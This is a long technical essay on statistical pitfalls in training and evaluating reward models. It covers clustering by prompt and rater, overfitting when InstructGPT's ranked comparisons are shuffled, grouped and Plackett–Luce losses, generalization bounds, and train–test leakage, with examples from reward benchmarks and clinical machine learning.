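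*Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) has the most relevant design because its prompts and raters are crossed. Seven students each read the same 60 pairs of short stories and chose the better story in each pair. The correlation between votes on the same pair was only 0.030, which gives a design effect of 1.18 for seven votes. The researchers also fitted 18 models with separate variances for pairs and readers, and the reader variance exceeded the pair variance in 12 of them.

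Allowing for differences between readers changed the study's conclusions. OpenAI's GPT-5, at its default setting, won 60% of 140 votes against the older GPT-4o. Treating those votes as independent gives an interval of about ±8 points, which excludes a tie. When the researchers resampled only the story pairs, GPT-5 came out ahead in at least 99.9% of resamples. But an interval that allowed for both pairs and readers ran from 43.4% to 77.5%, so another seven readers might well have preferred GPT-4o. The votes measure preference between two models rather than a reward model's correctness, and seven readers are too few to estimate the variance between readers precisely. Even so, the study shows that an analysis that allows for clustering by prompt can miss a larger source of uncertainty, the variation between readers.

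The emoji ratings support the same conclusion. *Two Emojis of Difference* calculates that a leaderboard based on three annotators would not reach the usual standard of reliability with any number of sentences, while 27 annotators would be enough with the existing 290. Leaving out one annotator put Claude 3 Haiku first, and leaving out a different one put it last. This problem should affect pairwise comparisons less, because a generous rater is generous to both responses. But a rater who favours a particular style will still favour it in every comparison.

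Language model benchmarks provide direct estimates of the effect of clustering when the outcome is correctness. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) compared standard errors with and without an adjustment for clustering on three benchmarks. The adjustment multiplied the standard error by 3.05 on DROP and 1.10 on RACE-H, which both ask several questions about each passage, and by 1.88 on MGSM, which translates each mathematics problem into several languages. Squaring these factors gives design effects of about 9.3, 1.2 and 3.5. MGSM has 2,500 questions based on 250 problems, so its design effect implies an intra-cluster correlation of about 0.28.

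Near-duplicates can make the correlation much higher. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026) tests models on industrial maintenance with about 45 questions for each underlying rule. Across 30 models, correctness had an intra-cluster correlation of 0.87 to 0.91 within rules. The design effect was about 40, which widened a typical interval from ±1.2 to ±7.5 points. Comparisons on a shared prompt are probably less alike than these questions, because the responses differ from pair to pair. A test set with many slight variations of one prompt could come closer to this level of correlation.

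These estimates all concern observed outcomes, and correlations for other quantities can be misleading. When two Claude models scored responses in the HelpSteer and HelpSteer2 datasets, 46% to 60% of the variance in scores lay between prompts (*Poolwise*, 2026). But adding a constant to every score for one prompt changes this share without changing how the responses to that prompt rank, so a reward model's scores can be strongly clustered by prompt even if its errors are only weakly clustered.

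Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, describes a similar problem. Some statistical models assume that a continuous score underlies each right-or-wrong result, and they estimate the share of that score's variance that lies between clusters. This share is larger than the correlation between the results themselves, so using it in Kish's formula overstates the design effect. In one of his simulations, the share was 0.3 and each cluster had 8 to 16 questions. Clustering multiplied the standard error by about 1.4, a design effect of about 2, but using 0.3 in Kish's formula would have given at least 3.1.

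The relevant correlation changes again when a developer compares two reward models on the same test set. If both models tend to make errors on the same prompts, the effect of prompt difficulty largely cancels out of the difference between their accuracies. *Who Gets Named* (2026) illustrates this with 2,400 answers from four language models to 120 prompts. An intra-cluster correlation of 0.258 within prompts reduced the effective sample size to 407 for comparisons between prompts. However, the shared prompts made comparisons between models more precise, so applying the design effect to them would have adjusted the precision in the wrong direction.

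The difference between two models can still be correlated within clusters, and even a tiny correlation matters when the clusters are very large. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) compared neighbouring models on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of 12,032 questions in 14 subject categories. For the models ranked third and fourth, the difference in correctness had an intra-cluster correlation of 0.0002 within categories. Because the average category has about 860 questions, the design effect was still 1.19.

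## Why do reward models overfit when comparisons from one prompt are shuffled apart?

A model overfits when it keeps improving on its training data while getting worse on new data. Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI saw this with InstructGPT's reward model. At first they shuffled the pairs from every ranking into one large dataset, which scattered the 6 to 36 pairs from each prompt across the training run. They report that "a single pass over the dataset caused the reward model to overfit".

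The researchers then used all the pairs from a prompt together in a single update. The overfitting stopped, and the reward model did much better on validation data, both in accuracy and in log loss (the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the rater's choice). They report no figures for either version, so readers can't tell how large the improvement was. The validation prompts came from customers who had no prompts in the training set. If pairs from one ranking had landed in both sets, the model could have scored well by remembering responses, and the overfitting would have been harder to see.

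### One pass that acts like several

In each update, the computer scores a batch of responses, compares the predicted probabilities with the raters' choices and adjusts the network's parameters slightly. One pass through the whole dataset is an epoch.

In a ranking of K responses, each response belongs to K − 1 pairs. Shuffling usually puts these pairs in different batches, so the reward model trains on the same response three times per epoch if K is 4, and eight times if K is 9. Ouyang and colleagues found that the reward model tends to overfit after one epoch, and they reason that repeating data within an epoch causes overfitting just as extra epochs do. The prompt is repeated even more often than the responses, since it is part of every pair.

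Repeats are especially harmful when the pairs come from one ranking. If a rater mistakenly ranks the worst of nine responses first, all eight of its pairs are wrong, and each one pushes its score up. Eight separate judgments would probably have included some correct ones. A large network can also fit the eight labels by learning something peculiar to that response, such as an unusual phrase, which doesn't help it score new responses. A response in fifth place has four wins and four losses, so the pushes on its score largely cancel. The responses at the top and bottom of long rankings are therefore the easiest to memorise.

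Other details of OpenAI's training fit this explanation. Changing the learning rate (which sets the size of each adjustment) by up to 50% made little difference, but the validation loss quickly got worse over several epochs of training.

### The grouped loss

For each ranking, the grouped version minimises

loss = −(1 / (K choose 2)) × the sum, over all pairs, of log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)),

where y_w is the response the rater placed higher, y_l is the one placed lower, and (K choose 2) = K(K − 1)/2 is the number of pairs. OpenAI put 64 prompts in each batch, which gives up to 64 × 36 = 2,304 pairs, or fewer once ties are dropped.

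If all nine responses start with equal scores, each pair pushes its winner's score up by 1/2 and its loser's down by 1/2. Averaging over the 36 pairs combines these pushes into one moderate update. The top response gets a total push of 8 × (1/2) / 36, or about 0.11, the fifth gets no net push, and the last gets about −0.11.

Grouping also saves computation. The network scores each response once and reuses that score in every pair, so a ranking of K responses takes K forward passes (runs of the network on one text). Ouyang and colleagues count one pass per pair for the shuffled version, which would mean 36 passes instead of 9 for the longest rankings. But each pair contains two responses, so the shuffled version would take 72 passes.

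### Three changes at once

Grouping comparisons by prompt reduced how often the network updated on each text, gave every prompt equal weight, and averaged similar errors within one update. OpenAI's comparison of grouped and shuffled training doesn't show how much each of these changes contributed to the reduction in overfitting.

Shuffling comparisons apart can greatly increase the number of updates per epoch. With 64 prompts per batch, an epoch over 33,207 prompts takes about 519 updates. If the shuffled batches had held 64 pairs each, an epoch would have taken between about 3,100 and 18,700 updates, depending on the lengths of the rankings.

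Equal weight comes from dividing by the number of pairs. Lambert gives this as a reason for the factor 1/(K choose 2): without it, prompts with more responses would contribute more to the loss simply because they generate more pairs. The effect is large even within InstructGPT's range of four to nine responses:

| | Ranking of 4 | Ranking of 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 6 | 36 |
| Pairs containing each response | 3 | 8 |
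| Texts to score if grouped | 4 | 9 |
| Texts to score if every pair is separate | 12 | 72 |
| Share of pairs if half the prompts have each length | 14% | 86% |
| Share of the weight if prompts count equally | 50% | 50% |

If raters tended to get nine responses for short, simple prompts and four for long ones, an unweighted reward model would mostly learn about short, simple prompts.

Giving each ranking equal weight isn't ideal for precision, because a ranking of nine responses contains more information than a ranking of four. If errors on one prompt have a correlation of 0.2, the design effect formula implies that the 6 pairs from a ranking of four carry as much information as 3 independent pairs, and the 36 pairs from a ranking of nine carry as much as 4.5. The most precise weighting would then count the longer ranking 1.5 times as much as the shorter one. Equal weighting is much closer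 to that than leaving the pairs unweighted, which counts the longer ranking six times as much.

Grouping a prompt's pairs in one batch confines their shared error to one update, instead of letting it push the parameters repeatedly. But averaging these similar errors doesn't make the update more accurate for a given number of pairs. With the same correlation of 0.2, a grouped batch of 2,304 pairs from 64 prompts is worth only about 290 independent pairs. A shuffled batch of the same size would cover many more prompts and give a better estimate of the direction in which to move the parameters.

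A few more training runs could separate the effects of repetition and unequal weighting. Shuffling the pairs but weighting each by 1/(K choose 2) would give prompts equal weight without grouping their pairs. Grouping the pairs without that factor would leave the prompts unequally weighted. Training on one random pair per prompt would remove the repetition but discard most of the data. Repetition is probably the main cause of the overfitting, because the model was so sensitive to extra epochs. Unequal weights can't be the whole explanation, since shuffled pairs would still repeat every response if all rankings had the same length.

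### Fitting the whole ranking

Grouping the pairs deals with the repetition, but the loss still treats 36 pairs from one ranking as 36 separate judgments. The Plackett–Luce model avoids this by treating a ranking as a series of choices, in which the rater picks the best of all K responses, then the best of those that remain, and so on. If A, B and C have scores a, b and c, the probability of ranking them in that order is

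P(A, then B, then C) = e^a / (e^a + e^b + e^c) × e^b / (e^b + e^c).

With equal scores, this probability is 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6, which is correct because three responses have six possible orders. Multiplying the probabilities of the three pairs gives 1/8 instead, because that also assigns probability to circular results, such as A beating B, B beating C, and C beating A.

A Plackett–Luce loss also needs only K forward passes, and it has K − 1 terms per ranking instead of K(K − 1)/2. Lambert notes that the early open models Starling 7B and 34B used such a loss. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao found in 2023 that fitting whole rankings also gives more precise estimates in large samples, but their result doesn't show that fitting whole rankings prevents overfitting during training.

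Plackett–Luce has two practical drawbacks. First, it doesn't weight prompts equally by itself. When all responses have equal scores, the loss is log(9!) = 12.8 for a ranking of nine and log(4!) = 3.2 for a ranking of four, so the longer ranking contributes four times as much. Second, it needs a strict order, but OpenAI's labelling interface encouraged raters to mark ties between responses of similar quality. A pairwise loss can leave out the tied pairs.

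### Overfitting to pairs with few comparisons

Reward models can overfit even when the labels don't come from a shared ranking. In *Iterative Data Smoothing*, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024) attribute this to the usual loss handling rarely compared pairs badly. In their main example, three responses have true scores of 1, 0 and 0. The dataset contains 1,000 comparisons of the first response with the second, but only one of the first with the third.

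The first response should beat the third 73% of the time, so there is a 27% chance that the third wins their only comparison. If it does, the loss on that comparison keeps falling as the third response's score rises further above the first's, so minimizing the loss would widen the gap without limit because of one vote. If the first response wins instead, the order is right, but the gap would still grow without limit.

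Stopping training early prevents this. Zhu and colleagues show that if all scores start equal, one update on the full dataset makes each score proportional to the response's wins minus its losses. In the example, the first response would typically win 731 and lose 269 of its comparisons with the second. Even if it lost its one comparison with the third, its total would be 461, compared with 1 for the third and −462 for the second. This correctly ranks the best response first, but the method is crude because it places the third response far above the second although their true scores are equal.

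Iterative Data Smoothing is meant to allow longer training. After each epoch, it replaces every label with a mixture of the old label and the model's current prediction:

new label = (1 − β) × old label + β × predicted probability.

With β = 0.7, the value used in the language model experiments, a label of 1 and a prediction of 0.6 give a new label of 0.72. If many comparisons in the data support a label, the model learns it before the label has changed much. A label with little support drifts towards 0.5, and the model stops fitting the original label.

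Zhu and colleagues tested the smoothing method on the prompts and responses in HH-RLHF. They replaced the human labels with labels drawn from the Bradley–Terry probabilities of a 6-billion-parameter reward model, which served as the ground truth. They then trained smaller reward models, with 125 million to 3 billion parameters. With ordinary labels, these models began to overfit after one or two epochs. With smoothing, the test loss kept falling until training converged. At the end of each epoch, the researchers also restored the version of the model with the lowest loss on a separate validation set, which may explain part of the steady fall.

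Because this experiment used simulated labels, it helps explain InstructGPT's overfitting. Each label was a separate random draw, so repeating the data was enough to cause overfitting without the dependence that a ranking creates. However, rare pairs can't fully explain what OpenAI saw, because grouping stopped the overfitting even though every pair remained as rare as before. Smoothing also has a drawback when an unusual label is correct, because it treats a sound judgment that nothing else in the data supports the same way as a rater's mistake.

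### Near-duplicate responses

Shared responses can distort a reward model even when there is plenty of data. In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) studied the standard method of training reward models, which maximises the Bradley–Terry likelihood with a penalty on large scores. They proved that adding a near-copy, or clone, of a response already in the dataset can substantially change the learned scores, even if the dataset reflects the raters' preferences exactly.

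This happens because the method ranks responses by their average win rate against all the responses in the data. Suppose there are three descriptions of Paris, about romance, art and food. Raters prefer romance to art 60% of the time, romance to food 55% of the time and art to food 70% of the time. Romance ranks first, with an average win rate of 57.5% to art's 55%. If a near-copy of the food description is added, the win rates against food count twice, which lowers romance's average to 56.7% and raises art's to 60%. Art now ranks first, even though the raters' preferences haven't changed.

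This reversal can happen only if raters disagree in ways that one set of scores can't represent. If a single Bradley–Terry model described everyone, a better response would have a higher win rate against every opponent, and duplicating an opponent could not change the order. The problem is therefore separate from overfitting, and collecting more labels of the same kind won't solve it.

Procaccia and colleagues found a similar reversal in an experiment with descriptions of Paris. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini wrote the descriptions and also played three types of rater, who valued food, art and romance differently. A reward model trained on the original data gave romance the highest average score, while one trained on data with added clones gave art the highest. The experiment used simulated raters and only one prompt, so it shows that clones can change a reward model's scores, but not how often they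 do. The researchers say that ordinary answers to this prompt may not divide so sharply by topic.

One remedy is to weight each response by how unusual it is. A response's weight is the share of all possible responses that lie closer to it than to any other response in the dataset, with distance measured between numerical representations of the texts. Each comparison then counts in proportion to the product of its two responses' weights. A response and its clone split roughly the weight that the original had alone, and in the Paris experiment, adding clones hardly changed the average scores for the three topics.

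InstructGPT's factor of 1/(K choose 2) gives each prompt equal weight, but it doesn't correct for near-duplicates. It still counts two nearly identical responses in one ranking as two opponents, and two paraphrases of one prompt as two prompts.

### How many comparisons learning theory counts

Learning theory puts limits on how much worse a model can do on new data than on its training data. For independent comparisons and an error measured between 0 and 1, a typical bound says that, with probability 1 − δ,

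true error ≤ training error + a complexity term + √(log(1/δ) / (2n)).

The complexity term is larger for more flexible models and usually shrinks as n grows. Counting dependent comparisons as independent overstates n, which makes the bound too optimistic.

Zhang and Amini (2022), in *Generalization bounds for learning under graph-dependence*, survey a way to correct this. Draw a dot for each comparison and a line between any two that may be dependent. Then colour the dots so that no line joins two of the same colour. The comparisons of each colour are independent, so the usual theory applies to them, and the results for the colours can be combined. The final bound has n/χ in place of n, where χ is roughly the smallest number of colours needed. (The exact quantity is the fractional chromatic number, which lets a dot be divided among several colours and can be slightly smaller.)

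Suppose comparisons are dependent only if they share a prompt, and every prompt has m comparisons. Each prompt's comparisons then need m colours, which other prompts can reuse, so n/χ = n/m, the number of prompts. If each of InstructGPT's 33,207 rankings had nine responses, the dataset would contain about 1.2 million pairs. With δ = 0.05, the last term of the bound would be 0.11 percentage points if all the pairs were independent, but 0.67 points if only pairs from different prompts were independent.

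Rankings of different lengths make the bound even worse. A dataset of 1,000 rankings of four responses has 6,000 pairs and a χ of 6, so the bound counts 1,000 comparisons. Adding one ranking of nine responses raises χ to 36 and cuts the count to 168. This drop shows how loose the bound is, since one extra ranking doesn't destroy most of the information in the data. *Learning from networked examples in a k-partite graph* (2013) makes the general point that a larger sample can give a poorer bound when every example has equal weight. Averaging the loss within each prompt first, as InstructGPT does, turns every prompt into a single observation and brings the count up to 1,001.

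The method also overstates the effect of shared raters, because the lines show whether comparisons are dependent but not how strongly. If each prompt went to one of 40 raters, and all of a rater's comparisons counted as dependent, the bound would treat the data as at most 40 independent comparisons. Its last term would then be at least 19 percentage points, which is too large to be useful. The design effect is much more realistic when the correlation within raters is small.

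A ranking can provide more information than one comparison if its responses are independent draws. In *Ranking and empirical minimization of U-statistics*, Clémençon, Lugosi and Vayatis analyse averages over all pairs from a sample, called U-statistics. There are many ways to choose four pairs with no response in common from a ranking of nine, and the mean of all these four-pair averages equals the average over all 36 pairs. The full average is therefore at least as reliable as an average of four independent pairs, or about K/2 independent pairs for a ranking of K responses.

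The variance shows when a ranking is worth more than that. Each of the 36 pairs shares a response with 14 others. If c is the correlation between the errors on two pairs that share a response, the ranking is worth

36 / (1 + 14c) independent pairs.

For independent responses, c can't exceed 1/2, so the ranking is worth at least 36/8 = 4.5 pairs, which is K/2. If c is 0.1, the ranking is worth 15 pairs. Clémençon and colleagues likewise prove that learning can be considerably faster than the K/2 argument suggests when the labels are not too noisy.

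Responses to one prompt are independent draws only once the prompt is fixed, and ranking more of them doesn't reduce the error from having sampled particular prompts. Assuming nine responses per ranking, the 1.2 million pairs could carry as little information as 33,207 independent pairs if prompts account for nearly all the error. If prompts had no effect of their own, the pairs would carry the information of at least 149,000 independent ones. That minimum doesn't hold for deliberately varied sets of responses like those in Community Alignment.

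*Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (Luo, Ge and colleagues, 2025) proves bounds that shrink as the number of comparisons grows, but it assumes that each comparison has its own freshly drawn prompt. Pairs taken from the same ranking share a prompt, so the raw number of pairs is not the right sample size for such a bound.

### Current practice

According to Lambert, developers usually train reward models for one epoch to avoid overfitting. When a prompt has several pairs, they typically put all of them in the same batch and average their losses. Many projects have changed the standard loss in other ways, but none of these changes has become accepted best practice.

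Grouping comparisons by exact prompt doesn't catch every repeat. Each prompt in HH-RLHF includes the earlier turns of its conversation, so one shuffled epoch trains the network on a typical conversation's opening message about four times. The first response the worker chose also reappears in the prompts of about three later comparisons. Keeping whole conversations together in a batch would extend OpenAI's remedy to this kind of data.

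## When does a random train–test split overstate held-out accuracy?

Shuffling comparisons before a train–test split scatters each prompt's pairs over both sets, so developers test the reward model on prompts, and often on responses, that it saw in training. Held-out accuracy then depends partly on how well the model recognises those prompts and responses, which doesn't help it judge responses to a new prompt.

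### What a model can gain by recognising a cluster

When clusters are large, a test comparison almost certainly shares its cluster with a training comparison. If a random 80% of comparisons go into the training set, a test comparison from a cluster of two has an 80% chance that the other one is in the training set. A ranking of four responses yields six comparisons, so if one is in the test set, the chance that at least one of the other five is in the training set is 1 − 0.2⁵, or 99.97%.

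Suppose a rater puts K equally good responses in a random order. Nothing in the text predicts the winner, so no model can beat 50% on a new prompt. But if a developer holds out one random pair from each ranking and trains on the rest, a model that remembers the training pairs can work out many of the missing ones. If A beat B and B beat C, then A must beat C. The model has to guess only when the two responses are neighbours in the ranking, which is true of K − 1 of the K(K − 1)/2 pairs, or a share of 2/K. It gets half of those guesses right, so its accuracy is

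1 − 2/K + 1/K = 1 − 1/K.

That is 75% for rankings of four and 89% for rankings of nine, from labels that contain no information about quality.

Overlap in prompts alone should matter less. Recognising a prompt doesn't help a reward model if it only raises or lowers both responses' scores by the same amount, because that cancels out when the scores are compared. The model also has to learn which answers to that prompt raters tend to prefer. For example, if raters preferred the answer with a particular tax rate in a training pair, the model might give a higher score to a test response with the same rate.

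### A split that raised one accuracy and lowered another

In *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States*, Kirin (2026) asked whether a language model that hasn't been trained as a reward model represents people's preferences internally. The model, Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, runs the same layers four times for every token (a word or part of a word). Kirin fed it the preferred and rejected responses from HH-RLHF pairs, recorded its activations, and trained probes (small classifiers) to predict from these activations which response people had preferred. The third version of the paper, from November 2026, corrects several errors in the first.

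One probe used the difference Δ between the activations for the preferred and rejected responses. Version 1 turned each pair into two rows, +Δ and −Δ, then split the rows at random. Because the probe's score is a weighted sum, its score for −Δ is the negative of its score for +Δ. If it had fitted one row of a pair in training, it was bound to get the other right in the test. The reported accuracy was 84.5%. When both rows of every pair are kept on the same side of the split, the accuracy is 61.5%, with a 95% interval from 60.5% to 62.6%.

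The split probably explains most of that 23-point drop, but other things changed too. Version 1 used only 1,000 examples, while version 3 used 32,000 pairs for training and 8,000 for testing. The small sample would have made the leak worse, because each set of activations contains 2,048 numbers and a probe trained on fewer than 1,000 rows could fit almost any labels. Version 2 had already split the data by pair, but it cut off the ends of long conversations, where the two responses differ. This made 7.7% of the test pairs identical. Version 2 counted all of these as errors, along with 34 pairs that were identical before truncation. Fixing this raised its accuracy from 56.5% to 60.6%.

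A second probe classified individual responses as preferred or rejected. Version 1 assigned the two responses in a pair to the training and test sets independently, so 74% of test responses had their partner in the training set. Partners share the conversation up to the final reply but have opposite labels. A probe that relied on features of the shared conversation would tend to give the test response its partner's label, which was always wrong. The probe's accuracy was 21.75%, far below chance. When both responses in a pair were kept in the same set, its accuracy was 54.9%. If it was equally accurate in version 1 on the 26% of test responses without a partner in training, its accuracy on the rest was only about 10%.

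Recognition in effect copies a label from a training example to a test example. That raises accuracy when the two labels agree and lowers it when they conflict. Ordinary preference data can produce both effects, because the top response in a ranking wins every comparison, while one in the middle wins some and loses others. An accuracy well below chance is therefore as suspicious as one that seems too high. Version 1 treated the low score as a discovery, citing the 63-point gap between the probes as evidence that the model represents preference as a relation between two responses rather than a property of each. When both probes rank the same pairs under the corrected split, the gap is 0.7 points, indistinguishable from zero.

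The 95.2% accuracy in version 1 came from a separate mistake. A small neural network that read both responses had learned to favour whichever came first, and version 1 always tested it with the preferred response first. Rerunning that test gives 94.9%, reversing the order gives 19.2%, and averaging the network's output over both orders gives 64.7%. A grouped split would not have revealed this bias, which is unrelated to overlap. Swapping the responses only changes the sign of the first probe's score, so testing both orders would not have revealed that probe's leak.

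Comparisons from the same conversation could still fall on both sides of the corrected split, because Kirin describes splitting by pair and doesn't mention conversations. A typical HH-RLHF conversation gave about four comparisons, and 32,000 pairs are about a fifth of the dataset. If Kirin drew the pairs at random, each of the three other comparisons from a test pair's conversation has a 20% chance of being in the training set, and the chance that at least one is there is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%.

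A random split probably overstates these probes' held-out accuracy only slightly. The earlier turns of a conversation are part of the input for both responses, so they largely cancel out of the difference between the two, and a probe with 2,048 weights has little capacity to memorise 32,000 pairs. A full-sized reward model could memorise far more. Grouping the pairs by the conversation's opening message before splitting them would be an easy way to check.

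### When removing overlap raises the score

Training data can also overlap with a public benchmark. RewardBench, released in 2024, tests whether a reward model scores a chosen response above a rejected one. In *Skywork-Reward*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained two reward models on about 80,000 pairs from public datasets, and one ranked first on RewardBench. The benchmark's maintainers then told the researchers that about 5,000 of their training prompts might overlap with the test prompts. These prompts came from a subset generated by Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which the maintainers suspected had been trained on the benchmark's prompts.

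Liu and colleagues removed the affected pairs from that subset, which left about 77,000, and retrained both models. Their average scores went up:

| RewardBench category | 8B model, original | 8B model, retrained | 27B model, original | 27B model, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 95.8 | 94.7 | 95.8 | 96.1 |
| Chat Hard | 87.3 | 88.4 | 91.4 | 89.9 |
| Safety | 90.6 | 92.7 | 92.0 | 93.0 |
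| Reasoning | 96.2 | 96.7 | 96.1 | 98.1 |
| Average | 92.5 | 93.1 | 93.8 | 94.3 |

One possible reason is that a shared prompt doesn't reveal the benchmark's answer. Llama wrote the responses in the training pairs, and the reward model ArmoRM labeled which was better. Liu and colleagues suspect that many of the removed pairs had labels that disagreed with RewardBench's preferences. If so, memorizing those pairs would have led the models to wrong answers, much as memorizing a partner's label did for Kirin's second probe.

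A change in training may also explain the gains. Besides removing pairs, Liu and colleagues used a small validation set to decide when to stop training the new models. The gains are only about half a point, which could be chance. On a later benchmark, RewardBench 2, the original 27B model scores 75.8 and the retrained one 75.3.

The first round of cleaning was also incomplete. Liu and colleagues looked for runs of 7 to 13 words shared by training and benchmark prompts. Cleaning reduced the number of matching training prompts from 5,402 to 445, but the number of benchmark prompts with a match fell only from 673 to 460. Removing every pair with a matching prompt hardly changed the scores, which suggests that overlap in prompts had little effect in either direction here. This comparison did not test the effect of overlap in responses, which should be much more damaging.

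Other training sets also contain prompts that match the benchmark. Preference 700K, a popular mixture of public datasets, has 15,349, and Nectar has 2,394.

Most reward model benchmarks have reused prompts from well-known tests of language models, but a few avoid overlap by using new ones. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) took about 70% of the 1,865 prompts in *RewardBench 2* from unreleased questions that people had asked chatbots. They also made sure that none of their prompts overlapped with twenty common tests of language models. This check matters when researchers study whether a reward model's score predicts how well the finished language model will do on those tests. It doesn't cover reward models' training data. New prompts don't need such a check at first, but they can end up in training sets once the benchmark is public.

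Leading models score at least 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the original RewardBench. Leakage isn't necessarily the cause, because the new prompts are harder and models have to pick the best of four responses instead of two, which lowers the accuracy of random guessing from 50% to 25%. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024), which introduced another benchmark, calls leakage "a very real possibility" and proposes continually adding new preferences from the public.

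### How to keep clusters together

A grouped split randomly assigns whole clusters of comparisons, rather than single comparisons, to the training or test set. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues split the data by user ID and also removed prompts with a shared opening passage. Splitting by user keeps one customer's similar requests together, while removing shared openings catches templates that several customers have copied. Two customers can still request the same thing in different words. The same contractors also judged responses on both sides of the split, so it couldn't test the reward model on unseen raters.

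The simplest way to find duplicates is to give each text a hash, a short code computed from its contents, and look for matching codes. *Information-Matched Auditing of Conversational Emotion-Shift Forecasting* (2026) did this for four collections of dialogues. In DailyDialog, 134 of the 1,000 test dialogues were exact copies of training dialogues, compared with one of 280 in MELD and none in the other two. The researchers removed the copies before choosing or testing any model, leaving 866 test dialogues in DailyDialog.

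Changing a single character changes a text's hash, so finding near-duplicates requires other methods. *BridgeAlign* (2026) used two to compare its preference data with nine benchmarks. One looks for any run of 13 words shared by two prompts. The other, MinHash, estimates the Jaccard similarity of two texts, which is the number of distinct short pieces they share divided by the number of distinct pieces in the two combined. *BridgeAlign* counted 0.7 or more as a near-duplicate. Neither method found any overlap, but that doesn't rule it out, because a prompt of ten words can't contain a run of 13 and a paraphrase may escape both methods.

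If the dataset is too small to spare a large test set, grouped cross-validation can use all the data for both training and testing. The analyst divides the clusters into, say, five groups (folds), trains on four, tests on the fifth, and repeats until each group has served as the test set. Training a large reward model five times takes a lot of compute, so the method suits probes and small models better. In *Using and understanding cross-validation strategies* (Little, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2017), Varoquaux advises against leaving out only one observation at a time, because such small test sets measure error poorly, and recommends test sets of 10–20% of the data.

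Grouping can force a developer to discard many comparisons when clusters are crossed. Suppose every rater judges every prompt, and the developer wants both the prompts and the raters in the test set to be new. Holding out 20% of each leaves 64% of the comparisons for training and 4% for testing. The developer has to discard the other 32%, which combine a training prompt with a held-out rater or a held-out prompt with a training rater.

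A reward model developer who is unsure whether to group comparisons by prompt, conversation or user could try them in that order and stop when held-out accuracy no longer falls. Roberts, Bahn and colleagues (2017) illustrate the same approach in *Cross-validation strategies for data with temporal, spatial, hierarchical, or phylogenetic structure*, using satellite data on 43 elk in Canada. A model of where elk choose to go seemed outstanding when tested on a random split of the recorded positions, but did notably worse when tested on elk left out of training. Testing it on elk whose home ranges didn't overlap with those in the training set made no further difference, so grouping by animal was enough.

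### How large the effect has been in other fields

Medical researchers have studied this problem closely, because their datasets often contain many recordings from each of a few patients. Saeb, Lonini and colleagues (2017) illustrate it in *The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning* with four people who each walk at a constant speed. Two are healthy and walk at 1 and 0.4 metres per second, and two have Parkinson's disease and walk at 0.6 and 0.2. If the training set contains some recordings of everyone, a classifier can identify each person by speed and diagnose all four correctly, but it does no better than chance on people who are not in the training set.

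They then compared the two kinds of split on smartphone recordings of 30 people doing six activities, such as walking and sitting. With a random split of the recordings, the error rate was about 2%, even with data from only two people. With a split by person, it was 27% for two people and fell to about 7% when they used all 30 and put more of them in each training set. In a simulation where they knew the true error on new people, splitting by person gave a close estimate, while splitting by recording gave one that was far too low. The gap between the two estimates narrowed as the number of people grew, because individuals became harder to identify. By the same logic, a random split should overstate accuracy more in a preference dataset with 500 prompts than in one with 50,000, if each prompt has the same number of comparisons.

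Saeb and colleagues also reviewed 62 papers that used phones or wearable sensors to predict medical outcomes. In 28 of them, the researchers split the data by recording. Among the papers that reported a usable accuracy, the median error was 5.6% when the data were split by recording and 13.0% when they were split by person. The papers dealt with different medical problems, so this gap doesn't directly measure the inflation, but it is in the same direction as the experiment's result.

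*Quantifying Methodological Inflation in Clinical Machine Learning* (2026) tested a method for detecting Parkinson's disease from voice recordings, measuring the chance that the model ranks a random patient above a random healthy person. Over ten repeated splits, this chance was 0.892 when the data were split by recording and 0.693 when they were split by person. The 95% interval for the difference ran from 0.087 to 0.330, so splitting by recording clearly inflated the result, but the size of the inflation was uncertain.

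A grouped split also makes it easier to see how much accuracy varies between clusters. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) gives a constructed example with 20 recordings from each of 30 people. Accuracy is 97.0% with a random split and 71.0% when all of a person's recordings are held out together. In the grouped split, accuracy for individual people ranges from 50% to 95%. A reward model's accuracy could vary in the same way across customers or topics, and this would not be visible in its average.

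*Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) lists 22 papers that found leakage of various kinds in 17 fields, affecting 294 studies. Kapoor and Narayanan looked for papers that reported errors, so the count shows that leakage is widespread but not what share of studies it affects.

An example closer to reward modelling comes from models that predict the visual quality of images and videos. *Critical analysis on the reproducibility of visual quality assessment using deep features* re-examined five publications that had reported exceptional results. The reimplemented methods performed far worse than reported. Deliberately adding leakage errors, such as an incorrect split, reproduced the published scores for four of the five.

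### When the model will meet the same clusters again

Splitting by cluster can also give the wrong answer. In a reply to Saeb and colleagues, Little argues that holding out whole people makes the training and test data differ in ways that a random split would not. A model may then do badly because its training data lacks a pattern it needs, not because a random split had overstated its accuracy. He would rather find and remove the misleading feature. He also warns that a grouped split can give false reassurance. If all the healthy people in a study are younger than the patients, a model that detects age will do well even when no person appears in both the training and test data. Similarly, if longer responses win on most prompts in a dataset, a reward model that favours length will do well on held-out prompts too.

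Saeb and colleagues argue that a diagnostic tool will be used on new patients, so its test has to include whatever makes new patients different. With a random split, they note, a model could seem to diagnose Parkinson's disease from the length of people's noses. Their argument is convincing for diagnosis, but it depends on how the tool will be used. Varoquaux makes the same distinction. If a model will predict the future health of patients whose data it was trained on, the training set should contain those patients' earlier records and the test set their later ones.

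*Learning Disease vs Participant Signatures* (2017) proposes a permutation test that shuffles labels to check whether a classifier relies on identity. A similar test would work for preference data. A developer could reverse every label in a random half of the prompts, retrain, and measure accuracy with the usual random split. Quality would no longer predict the labels on a new prompt, so any accuracy reliably above 50% would have to come from recognising clusters. This would separate recognition from Little's alternative explanation with one extra training run.

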